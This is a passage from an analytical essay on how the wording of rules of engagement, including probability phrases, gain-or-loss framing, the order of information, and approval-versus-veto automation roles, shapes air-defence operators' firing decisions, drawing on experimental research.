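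Individuals seem much steadier. The same participants saw four of the phrases twice without being told, and gave the same figure again 84 per cent of the time. Memory may explain part of this, because the repeats were on the same chart. If this consistency holds over months, though, an instructor who watched one operator through many drills would see steady behaviour and have little reason to suspect that the next operator uses a different threshold.

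Intelligence agencies have tried to solve this problem with official dictionaries that give each phrase a range of probabilities. Ho and colleagues found that the American and British dictionaries disagreed on every phrase, and that British analysts' readings mostly fitted the American dictionary better than the British one. Dictionaries based on how analysts use the words did better. The ranges in the best one covered 79 per cent of the British analysts' readings, compared with 53 per cent for the American dictionary and 56 per cent for the British.

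Official definitions of probability phrases help more when they appear beside the phrase than when readers have to look them up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, most of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports. Some saw only the phrase, some could click through to a table of official ranges, some could hover over the phrase to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets beside it. Fewer than half of those with the table clicked on it. The ranges readers gave for the phrases overlapped with the official ones by 32 per cent when they saw the phrase alone, 39 with the table, 40 with the hovering text and 66 with the brackets.

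Those scores understate how well the readers did. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent, inside the official range of 55 to 80, scored only 60 per cent for agreement because their range was narrower. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalysed the same data without that penalty. Agreement rose to 51 per cent with no guidance and 82 per cent with numbers in brackets. The ranking barely changed, so the evidence that a number beside the phrase helps is fairly convincing, at least for civilians reading at home.

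Operators who work from a card are in much the same position as the readers with the table, because the definition may be in an annex they last saw in a briefing. If a headquarters wants "reasonable certainty" to mean 95 per cent, it should put the number next to the phrase.

Readers disagreed more about the meaning of negative phrases than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues also describe a medical study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given both phrases the same probability. A threshold for firing would probably work better if it stated how likely a contact must be to be hostile, rather than how unlikely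 it must be to be civilian.

### Does a stricter phrase make people stricter?

So far the evidence concerns what readers think a phrase means. The best evidence on whether they then act differently comes from courts. The three main standards of proof in Anglo-American law are, in ascending order, the preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

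In experiments published in 1985, Kagehiro and Stanton compared legal definitions of standards of proof with numerical ones. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, which reviews this line of research, reports that with numerical definitions, stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff (the party bringing the case), as intended. Definitions that combined the number with the legal language also had this effect, but purely verbal definitions did not.

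The three standards are very different in law, but people who received them in words alone did not reliably act on the difference. This is more worrying for a drafter than the spread of readings among analysts. A headquarters that replaced "reasonable certainty" with "high confidence" after an accident might see no change in when crews fire and wrongly conclude that its operators had ignored the order.

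Operators at a console may respond differently, because the cases were civil disputes and nobody deciding them was in danger from a wrong answer. Operators also practise, so drills could give "high confidence" a meaning that the words alone don't carry. Crews would then be applying a threshold they learned in drills, and the phrase would only be a name for it.

Judges have the same difficulty with words and sometimes fall back on numbers. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes an appeal in Washington, DC, where the only evidence against the accused was eyewitness testimony. Two of the three judges held that a certainty level of "seven or eight" was too low for a guilty finding. The legal standard had no official number, so they relied partly on a 1971 survey in which judges had put proof beyond a reasonable doubt above 70 to 80 per cent.

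"Positive identification" has a similar problem in military rules. A card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before they fired, and defined it as a reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. The definition is as open to interpretation as the term, and arguably weaker, because "positive" suggests that no doubt remains while "reasonable certainty" allows some. A soldier who remembers only the term may therefore hold fire when one who remembers the definition would shoot.

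Self-defence adds a standard with no stated degree of certainty. Under the standing rules of engagement from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a "hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". An aircraft flying straight at the warship might be demonstrating hostile intent or might be lost. If the crew treats firing on it as self-defence, they have to judge whether hostile intent has been "demonstrated", and the headquarters' choice between "reasonable certainty" and "high confidence" may not affect whether they fire.

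### Experts and the word "excessive"

Specialists might agree more closely than students or the public. International humanitarian law provides a good test because it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. "Excessive" sets a threshold on deaths instead of probability, and people who apply the word professionally have strong reasons to think about what it means.

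*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. Participants read about wartime attacks on two targets, an enemy's main headquarters and a fairly small air base, and were told there was no less harmful way to achieve the aim. They could answer that an attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name.

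*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a report on the experiment in Hebrew, gives the medians. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Laypeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

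A quarter of the officers who named a number would have accepted no more than 30 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. A few gave enormous numbers, which raised the officers' mean to 11,448. The table leaves out people who chose one of the extreme answers, so disagreement across the full sample was even wider. The officers' answers did not differ significantly by combat experience.

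The experts understood the rule in general terms. They mostly avoided the extreme answers, and on average the same officer or academic allowed more deaths in an attack on the headquarters than in one on the air base, as the principle requires. Laypeople chose the extremes far more often and did not reliably distinguish the targets. So people with expertise seem to have learned which considerations matter without acquiring a shared scale for weighing them.

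Some of the spread may have little to do with the word. The scenarios did not quantify the military value of destroying the headquarters, so an officer who imagined that it would end the war could reasonably accept more deaths than one who imagined a week's disruption. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones, which could reflect different training or values. Because the researchers never varied the wording, their results don't show how much of the disagreement a better definition would remove.

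In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers argue that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, responds that armies should concentrate on procedure, meaning the checks before an attack and the investigation afterwards. That is sensible for a planned strike, when a staff has several hours to decide. It helps someone at a console with only seconds much less, unless the staff has done the weighing beforehand and given her a limit to apply.

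### Weapons tight, weapons free

Air defence has long used short orders that seem to avoid these problems. In American and NATO usage, "weapons tight" allows crews to fire only at targets they recognize as hostile. "Weapons free" allows them to fire at anything they have not positively recognized as friendly. "Weapons hold", the most restrictive status, allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The terms are meant to be rigid. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02*, was mandatory across the department and said that its terminology should normally be used unaltered.

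A crew under weapons tight may fire only at contacts recognized as hostile, while a crew under weapons free may fire at any contact not recognized as friendly. The two orders differ only for contacts that nobody has identified, which the crew must leave alone under weapons tight but may shoot at under weapons free. Switching between the orders therefore reverses the rule for cases of doubt.

The model shows how large the change is. For simplicity, assume that every contact is either hostile or friendly, that half are hostile, and that d is 2. Under weapons tight the crew fires only if it is sure that a contact is hostile, while under weapons free it fires unless it is sure that the contact is friendly. Each cell gives the share of friendly contacts engaged, then the share of hostile contacts engaged.

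| Order | "Recognized" means 70% sure | "Recognized" means 90% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons tight | 7.7%, 72% | 1.8%, 46% |
| Weapons free | 28%, 92% | 54%, 98% |

For a crew that requires 90 per cent certainty, the change of order raises the share of friendly contacts it engages from 1.8 to 54 per cent. Any plausible disagreement about "reasonable certainty" would have a much smaller effect.

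Demanding more certainty before recognizing a contact prevents false engagements under weapons tight but causes them under weapons free, because crews recognize fewer friendly contacts as friendly. An instructor who tells crews to be "absolutely positive" about every identification is therefore giving them dangerous advice for weapons free. It would be safer to tell them which mistake to avoid.

Sorting aircraft into friendly and hostile also leaves out airliners, which are neither in the usual military sense. Under the literal definition of weapons free, a crew may fire on an airliner it has not recognized as friendly. The law of war still protects the passengers, and other control measures, such as protected air corridors, may keep the airliner out of danger. But a crew that remembers only the definition has no category for it. A third software tag for civilian traffic would help only if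 the order also specified what to do when that tag appears.

### Putting a number in the rule

Because people can interpret these phrases so differently, the rule could instead require 95 per cent certainty. Numbers worked better than words in the standard-of-proof research, and they reduced disagreement when Wintle and colleagues added them in brackets beside the phrases. American headquarters have also set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level.

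A 95 per cent threshold in a rule of engagement expresses the commander's choice to treat a false engagement as 19 times as bad as a missed one. A commander is entitled to make that choice, just as a legislature is entitled to set a speed limit. The usual objection is that percentages look more precise than they are, and analysts have resisted them partly because readers might think somebody had measured or calculated them. That objection has force when an analyst forecasts a war, but it fits a rule of engagement badly because the threshold isn't an estimate.

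A numerical threshold is still imprecise in practice, because the operator has to judge whether she has reached 95 per cent. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites research showing that people's intuitive numerical probabilities are poorly calibrated and overconfident. If only 80 per cent of the borderline contacts she calls 95 per cent certain turn out to be hostile, her rule works as an 80 per cent rule, and in the model she engages 4.5 per cent of non-hostile contacts instead of 0.7 per cent. A verbal threshold would not correct her overconfidence either, but it might make headquarters less confident that the problem was solved.

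A number can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues note that people may read a figure as a minimum, a maximum or an approximation, so the order should say "at least 95 per cent". With the values in the table, only about 2 per cent of the contacts engaged by an operator using that threshold are not hostile, because most contacts above the threshold are well above it. Critics might still misread the order as permission to be wrong one time in twenty, and a government lawyer may not want to explain the difference after an airliner has been shot down. Ho and colleagues suggest that people sometimes avoid numbers because numbers expose errors and make it easier to hold someone accountable, which from the passengers' point of view is a reason to use them.

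Experience in intelligence suggests that reluctance to use numbers can fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit whose director, Alan Barnes, had analysts add a score out of ten to their verbal judgments from 2004 to 2011. The analysts disliked using numbers at first, especially percentages, but got used to it. Barnes also reported that the scores made people pay more attention to the judgments. This is one manager's account of his own reform, and his analysts had time to think, but it shows that professionals can keep a numerical system working for years.

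A more serious problem arises when the software also displays a score. If the order requires 95 per cent and the screen shows 96, the operator may consider the question settled and ignore her own evidence, including evidence the software never had, such as a radio call from the aircraft. "Reasonable certainty" at least leaves her something to judge. The order could reduce the risk by stating that the threshold applies to her overall assessment, of which the system's score is only one part, though an operator with four seconds left may well rely on the score alone.

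For most rules, the best-supported choice is probably to keep the phrase and put the number beside it, as in "reasonable certainty (at least 95 per cent)". Crews would also need drills with feedback on how often they were right when they felt that sure, because otherwise they couldn't judge when they had reached 95 per cent. A commander unwilling to print a number could choose one privately and use it to score the drills. Crews would learn the threshold by practice, but anyone who joined the ship later with only the card would have to guess it.

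## The same facts stated as gains or losses, and in a different order

Writers can show an operator how sure she must be by putting a number beside a phrase, but her orders and briefings also describe what will happen if she fires or holds fire. The writers can describe the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost, and put the alarming facts first or last.

### Saving 200 or losing 400

In a classic experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease outbreak expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600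 would.

The two versions describe the same programmes. But Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) recount in *An information processing view of framing effects* that 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option, while 78 per cent of the second group chose the gamble.

The problem can be restated as a choice between two strikes. Suppose a rocket salvo will kill 600 civilians in a town unless it is stopped. Bombing the nearest launchers is certain to save 200 of the civilians. Bombing the command post has a one-third chance of stopping the whole salvo and a two-thirds chance of stopping none of it. A staff officer could truthfully write that bombing the launchers "saves 200" or that it "leaves 400 to die". If commanders reacted as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, most would bomb the launchers after reading the first wording and the command post after reading the second.

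Tversky and Kahneman explained such reversals with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life affects them less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose the felt value of saving or losing a number of lives is the square root of that number. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure strike looks better. When the outcomes are stated as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a weight of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a weight of 16.3, so the gamble looks better. In the theory, losses also affect people more than equal gains, but the reversal doesn't depend on this, because it makes both options in the second version worse in the same proportion.

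The wording of a rule based on these descriptions can change which target it selects. "Choose the strike that is certain to save lives" selects the launchers, while "Never choose a strike that is certain to leave people to die" selects the command post. Both phrases truthfully describe bombing the launchers, so a drafter might swap one for the other to adjust the tone and accidentally change the target.

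The operator on the warship has a somewhat different problem, since she may have to weigh her crew's lives against those of an airliner's passengers. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read versions that used the word "kill" and half read versions that used "save". The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced participants' choices.

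In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. The order affected answers when the problems were all of one kind but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that framing effects did not always appear and were not always large. A drafter could expect "fire to save the crew" and "hold fire to avoid killing passengers" to lead operators toward different decisions, but could not use these results to predict how large the difference would be.

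### Officers considering an airstrike

There is little evidence from the military. Breivik reviewed studies of risk-taking in the armed forces and found only a small body of research, which varied widely in its theories, methods and samples.

*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) reports one of the larger experiments. The 187 participants were American officers and defence civilians in the US Air Force's senior professional courses, with about 15 years' service on average. They read online about a proposed airstrike in a fictitious country. The target was a meeting of either enemy deputy commanders or two low-level operatives, and the estimate of civilian deaths was either 5 or 30. Roblyer also varied whether American forces were winning or losing the war.

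Support for an attack depended on both the target and the expected number of civilian deaths. Seventy per cent of participants supported attacking the commanders, compared with about 55 per cent for the operatives. Support was 72 per cent when the estimate was 5 deaths and 54 per cent when it was 30. Whether the war was going well made no significant difference overall. It seemed to matter only in the hardest dilemma, where killing the commanders would also kill 30 civilians. In that case, 75 per cent supported the strike if their side was losing and 54 per cent if it was winning.

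Fewer than 60 people faced that dilemma, and a gap of 21 points between two groups of about 28 would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Roblyer's analysis, which adjusted for how participants were leaning before they learned how the war was going, gave much stronger evidence of a difference, but the evidence was borderline on a scale that also counted how certain they were. The background information may also have been too weak to show its full effect. Only 78 per cent of participants could correctly say afterwards whether American forces were winning, and most of the wrong answers came from people whose side was losing.

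Losing a war also changes the facts, not just how they are described. A commander might reasonably accept more civilian deaths to stop enemy leaders whose side is close to victory. Roblyer reports a similar pattern in six years of Israeli operations during the second intifada, but those decisions also followed real changes in events. His work shows that context can influence experienced officers in a difficult case, but it doesn't establish whether they would react to two wordings of the same facts.

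Officers' willingness to take risks also depends on what is at stake. Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, surveyed about 300 US Army officers and found them bolder in combat decisions than in financial ones. Senior officers tended to be bolder than junior ones. Jou and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, who chose the safe option 36 per cent of the time when lives were in danger and 61 per cent of the time when property was. Framing experiments about money are therefore a poor guide to how often an operator would choose the risky option, although they may still show that wording can influence that choice.

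### A 50 per cent chance of success, or of failure

*Shaping Choices* (2025) comes closer to a strict framing test in a military setting, but its participants were 274 American undergraduates. They read about either an operation against a militant leader in a residential building or explosives in a village, with civilians at risk in both. Half read the scenario in military jargon, and the other half also had a version simplified by an AI tool. The assessment that followed presented the same odds as either a 50 per cent likelihood of success or a 50 per cent likelihood of failure.

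Students rated military action as more desirable when they read about success, with an average of 6.43 compared with 5.88 under the other framing, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But when they had to say yes or no to the action, neither the framing nor the simplified language had a significant effect.

A yes-or-no answer is less sensitive than a rating, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on the decision. Still, researchers who measure only how an operation sounds may overstate the effect of wording on the decision. The warship operator's choice is also yes-or-no, and she might feel slightly better about firing without firing at any more contacts, unless a contact was so close to her threshold that a small change of feeling changed her decision.

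The AI-simplified text also raised desirability, from 5.74 to 6.48, a larger difference than the framing produced. A staff that used a language model to shorten its briefings might make operations more appealing without intending to. However, students in the simplified condition had also read the jargon, so the extra reading could explain some of the difference. They did not score significantly better on comprehension. The workload results are hard to use because the results section reports higher workload with the simplified text, while the discussion reports lower workload.

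### The same radar picture in a different order

The order in which facts arrive, like their wording, can change how they appear. The evidence on order comes from people who do nearly the same job as the warship operator.

Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested US Army Patriot officers on simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions when they received the same information in a different order. An effect on engagement is much stronger evidence for this subject than a change in students' ratings, but the study did not change any rules.

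The experiments drew on a model of belief-updating by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model assumes people start from their current belief and adjust it after each new item. It also assumes that a given piece of contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one, while supporting evidence has more effect on a weak belief.

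Suppose the operator starts out 50 per cent certain that a contact is hostile. A fast approach toward the ship closes 60 per cent of the gap between her current belief and 100 per cent. A transponder reply that fits a civilian flight reduces her current belief by 30 per cent. These figures are invented to show the mechanism.

| Order of information | Start | After first item | After second item |
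| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast approach, then civilian reply | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| Civilian reply, then fast approach | 50% | 35% | 74% |

If her threshold is 70 per cent and she waits for both items, she fires only when the fast approach comes last. The order would make no difference under Bayes' rule, because each item would multiply the odds by a fixed amount.

But it is a large assumption that she will wait for both items. If she fires as soon as her belief passes 70 per cent, she will also fire in the first row, at 80 per cent, before the civilian reply arrives. Time pressure can therefore make the first item decisive even for someone who gives more weight to the latest one.

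Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* that whether the latest item outweighs earlier ones depends on whether officers can explain it away. An operator who has decided that a contact is an airliner might attribute its sudden descent to engine trouble and keep her first impression. If she can think of no innocent explanation, the descent will probably outweigh that impression.

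The order of information matters when writing a checklist or designing a display. A check for civilian traffic might count for more immediately before firing than at the start of the procedure, but only if the crew can't explain away the result. The procedure would need testing on a simulator before anyone relied on this benefit. A designer who makes the "hostile" tag appear before the track history has also chosen an order for the operator, perhaps without noticing.

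### What weakens the effects

Gain and loss wordings also changed choices in experiments that included professionals. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments on 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local-government leaders and hospital leaders. Each participant answered a version of the disease problem, rewritten to be about pensions, layoffs or salary negotiations, in both gain and loss wordings. People took more risk under the loss wording in all four experiments. Whether they were choosing for themselves or for a client or colleague made no consistent difference.

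Experience doesn't reliably remove order effects either. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological problem and a normal brain scan. They thought a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain was less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case rather than the beginning. Both more and less experienced doctors showed the effect.

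These professionals judged single cases on paper and got no feedback. An air-defence operator who has had feedback on hundreds of drills might do better on familiar tracks. But the Patriot results make it risky to rely on that, and some of the contacts that worry a crew most will be unlike anything in the drills.

Working in a crew does not clearly protect operators from framing and order effects. Milch (2008) gave a risky-choice problem to individuals and to groups that already existed outside the experiment, and found a similar framing effect in both. Adelman's two-person Patriot teams also interpreted the same information differently when its order changed. Two people who have read the same card and are watching the same screen may make the same mistake.

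Explaining the reason for the trade-off seems more promising. Jou and colleagues suspected that many people who read "200 will be saved" never think about the other 400, because nothing in the disease problem explains why saving some means losing the rest. They gave 320 students eight problems about lives or property, with or without an explanation of that link. In one problem, the explanation was that there was only enough medicine to cure 200 patients, and that dividing it among all 600 would give a one-third chance that everyone survived. In a second experiment, they gave another 160 students one problem each.

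| Share choosing the sure option | Gain wording | Loss wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, no explanation | 64% | 36% |
| First experiment, with explanation | 48% | 46% |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 70% | 22% |
| Second experiment, with explanation | 48% | 40% |

The explanation removed nearly all of the effect in the first experiment. The remaining 8-point gap in the second was not statistically significant, but with about 40 students in each group, a modest effect could have remained undetected.

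Students' memories fit this account. In the second experiment, Jou and colleagues distracted students with another task, then asked them for the number the problem had left out, such as how many people would die when it had mentioned only how many would be saved. Of the students who had not read the explanation, 41 per cent answered correctly, compared with 89 per cent of those who had. Almost everyone could recall the numbers the problem had stated.

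But the explanation added facts to the problem. A limited supply of medicine makes the choice look like deciding which patients deserve to live, and many students said that everyone should have an equal chance. Some of the change may therefore reflect a new moral problem rather than a better understanding of the old one.

Describing both outcomes without explaining why they are linked may be less effective. In preliminary tests, Jou and colleagues found that reminding people that one outcome implied the other greatly reduced framing effects when the reason was already obvious, as in a bet where one side's gain is the other's loss, but did very little in the disease problem. By analogy, a briefing on the rocket attack would be more complete if it said "saves 200 and leaves 400 to die", but the officer should also explain that the aircraft can reach only some of the launchers in time.

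Time to think might also help, but not much unless something prompts the reader to consider the missing outcome. Mayiwar notes that researchers commonly attribute framing effects to intuitive processing, which more deliberate thought could correct. But Jou and colleagues set no time limit, and without an explanation their students still showed a gap of 28 points in the first experiment.

Mayiwar also cites Philip Tetlock's argument that people resist common biases better when they expect to justify their decisions. The warship operator would expect to justify shooting down an airliner. She may worry less about an inquiry into a missile she let through, since the missile might kill her. Accountability could therefore make her more cautious about firing without making her decisions more consistent.

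Of these protections, the operator reliably has only her training and the expectation of an inquiry. With a few seconds left, she can't work out what her order leaves unsaid, and she probably can't read a longer one. Her instructors can explain the reasons beforehand, using drills to show how holding fire endangers the crew and how firing endangers passengers. The card can then briefly remind her of both dangers.

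### "Protect the unit" and "avoid civilian harm"

Suppose a headquarters is choosing between "Protect the unit" and "Avoid civilian harm" as the main sentence on the operator's card. These are different rules, not gain and loss versions of the same rule, because the first concerns only the harm from a missed engagement and the second only the harm from a false one.

The threshold formula F/(F + 1), where F is how many times worse a false engagement is than a missed one, shows how far apart the two cards are. An operator who cared only about protecting the unit would set F at zero and fire at anything with the slightest chance of being hostile. One who cared only about avoiding civilian harm would set F infinitely high and hold fire unless completely certain the target was hostile. Real operators know they have both duties and would not go to either extreme, but a headquarters that swapped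 one card for the other would still change the rule.

A strictly equivalent pair would have to keep the threshold the same:

- "Engage only if the contact is at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile."
- "Hold fire if the contact is more than 5 per cent likely not to be hostile."

The two sentences permit the same shots, so a difference in firing between similar crews would be a framing effect, provided the crews had understood them.

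A card that includes both duties is harder to classify. "Protect the unit and avoid civilian harm" contains the same instructions as "Avoid civilian harm and protect the unit", but an operator could reasonably take whichever comes first as the priority. The headquarters should state whether either duty takes priority rather than leave operators to infer it from the order. A fuller version might read: "Holding fire can lead to crew deaths, and firing can lead to civilian deaths. Engage only if the contact is at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile." This mentions both dangers and uses a threshold to set the balance between them. Because it is longer, the operator would need to know it before the contact appears.

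## Approve, veto or monitor: words that give the human a role

The wording that makes an operator responsible for approving, vetoing or monitoring determines what the battery does while she is still deciding, which an order to fire only at 95 per cent certainty does not specify. If the battery needs her approval, it holds fire while she hesitates, but if it fires unless she stops it, her hesitation lets it fire. The wording therefore also determines the outcome of every case she doesn't get to, which in a heavy attack may be most of them.

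Engineers often place these roles on a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. In the version Cummings and Guerlain use in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto its suggestion, and at level 7 it acts and then has to inform the human. Researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Monitoring corresponds roughly to level 7, although a person who monitors a weapon may also be able to switch it off.

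### What happens when the operator does nothing

Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, 10 of which are wrong. The operator has time to examine 60, picks them at random and catches every error among them. On average, she will reject 6 wrong proposals and pass 54 correct ones. The 40 she never examines will contain 4 wrong proposals and 36 correct ones.

If the machine needs her approval to attack, those 40 lapse. No wrong attack takes place, but the ship misses 36 correct ones. If the machine can attack unless she vetoes, the 40 go ahead, and all 90 correct attacks take place along with 4 wrong ones. Her care and the software's accuracy are the same in both cases.

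| Proposals she can examine | Approval: wrong attacks | Approval: correct attacks lost | Veto: wrong attacks | Veto: correct attacks lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 72 | 8 | 0 |

The operator's role matters more when she has less time. A crew facing a salvo of missiles can't accept losing 72 of 90 intercepts, which is the usual argument for automatic modes in air defence. A staff planning strikes on buildings can often keep an unexamined proposal until the next day, so a lapse may only delay the strike.

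The choice of role also implies a threshold of certainty for firing. In this example, an unexamined proposal is 90 per cent likely to be correct, so a veto lets the machine fire at 90 per cent certainty whenever the operator runs out of time. A headquarters that requires 95 per cent certainty but gives her only a veto has therefore issued contradictory rules.

Monitoring can be worse than a veto, depending on when the operator learns of each engagement. If she learns of it only as the weapon fires, she cannot check it in time to prevent that attack. She may find a pattern of errors and switch the system off, but that protects only the people it would have attacked later.

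### Consent without checking

The example assumes the operator has perfect judgment about anything she examines. Airline pilots in a similar position did much worse. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions, and the pilots could disallow them. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

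The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

On the warship, the operator might approve an attack on one contact while the battery applies her consent to the rest of the formation. A button marked "Approve" doesn't show her how far her approval extends. "Engage this contact only" would at least state a limit, provided the battery kept to it. But Olson and Sarter attributed the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback and trouble predicting the automation, so she would probably also need a display of what the battery is about to do.

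*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) reports related findings from Olson's doctoral research. Pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state when an automated system loaded clearances for them. They were then less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed instead, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by trying to fix an autopilot they assumed was faulty.

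Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. If weapon crews follow the same pattern, a certificate from initial training is weak evidence of how well somebody will check proposals two years later.

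In a test closer to weapons use, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering undergraduates to choose which in-flight Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect to a newly discovered target. The students worked from a printed table and circled an answer while a classmate timed them. In one trial, icons showed an algorithm's ranking of the three best missiles, and in the other there were no recommendations. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

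The students decided faster with recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The designers left recommendations out of their next prototype.

This is decent evidence that a recommendation influences people even when they have information against it. The students' task was to choose a missile. They didn't have to accept or reject a single proposal, so the study didn't test approval, and they didn't decide whether a target was lawful. In the trials with wrong recommendations, they also had to take in an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made those trials harder with or without the icons.

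Suppose the operator in the example of 100 proposals catches only half the errors she examines. Now 3 wrong attacks take place under approval and 7 under a veto, because approval still blocks the 4 wrong proposals she never reached. But if she gets into the habit of approving everything, all 10 wrong attacks take place, as they would under a veto with no operator present.

### Experiments with a veto

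In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper ran a simulation in which one person directed several unmanned aircraft. They compared manual control with automation that acted only if the person consented and automation that acted unless the person vetoed it. People performed best when the automation needed their consent. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by the same group found no difference. They also point out that both studies used the same level of automation for flying, navigation and the mission. An advantage for consent could therefore have come from any of these, and might not extend to a rule about firing.

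Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help operators received with the mission. Their 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, who each supervised four armed drones attacking air defences. At the highest setting, the software armed and fired the weapons when preset rules of engagement were met. These rules required a drone to be at its assigned target, already armed and within its time window. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box appeared that let the operator veto the action.

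The operator at this setting was still responsible for judging whether each shot was appropriate. The veto arrangement produced the best results on several measures of performance, but its users also showed signs of automation bias. At the lower settings, operators fired the weapons themselves. No setting had the machine wait for approval, and only 12 people took part, so the experiment can't show whether a veto leads to more wrong attacks than an approval button would.

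A veto also requires the operator to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They taught the rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then had them resolve invented incidents together. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, when there was little evidence of trouble. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse.

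Automatic alerts did not solve the problem, because whoever set them had to choose the trigger in advance and typically set it too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also recount that when steelworks installed automated process control in the 1970s, supervisors often let faults grow because they did not know how their intervention would interact with the machine's corrections.

A warship's operator with orders to "intervene when necessary" has to judge when that is. If she stops the battery at the first odd sign, she may have to explain why she left the ship undefended, but if she waits until she is sure, the missile will already have been fired. Her order could instead name something she can see, such as "Stop the engagement if the contact gives a civilian transponder reply." That is easier to follow under pressure than an instruction to step in if the system is misjudging the contact,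 but it covers only the errors the drafter thought of.

### The machine's default and the rule's default

The experiments with consent and exception changed both what the machine did and what the operators were told, so their results can't separate the effect of the control scheme from the effect of the words that describe it. A rule can also reverse the machine's default by telling the operator what to do about proposals she hasn't checked. The table applies two such rules to the 40 unexamined proposals.

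| Control scheme | "Block anything you have not checked" | "Allow anything you have no reason to doubt" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine waits for approval | She does nothing, and 40 lapse | She approves 40 unchecked |
| Machine fires unless vetoed | She vetoes 40 unchecked | She does nothing, and 40 go ahead |

If the operator follows the rule exactly, its wording determines the outcome. Whichever machine she has, the proposals she hasn't examined lead to four wrong attacks under "allow" and none under "block". The control scheme changes only how many times she must press a button.

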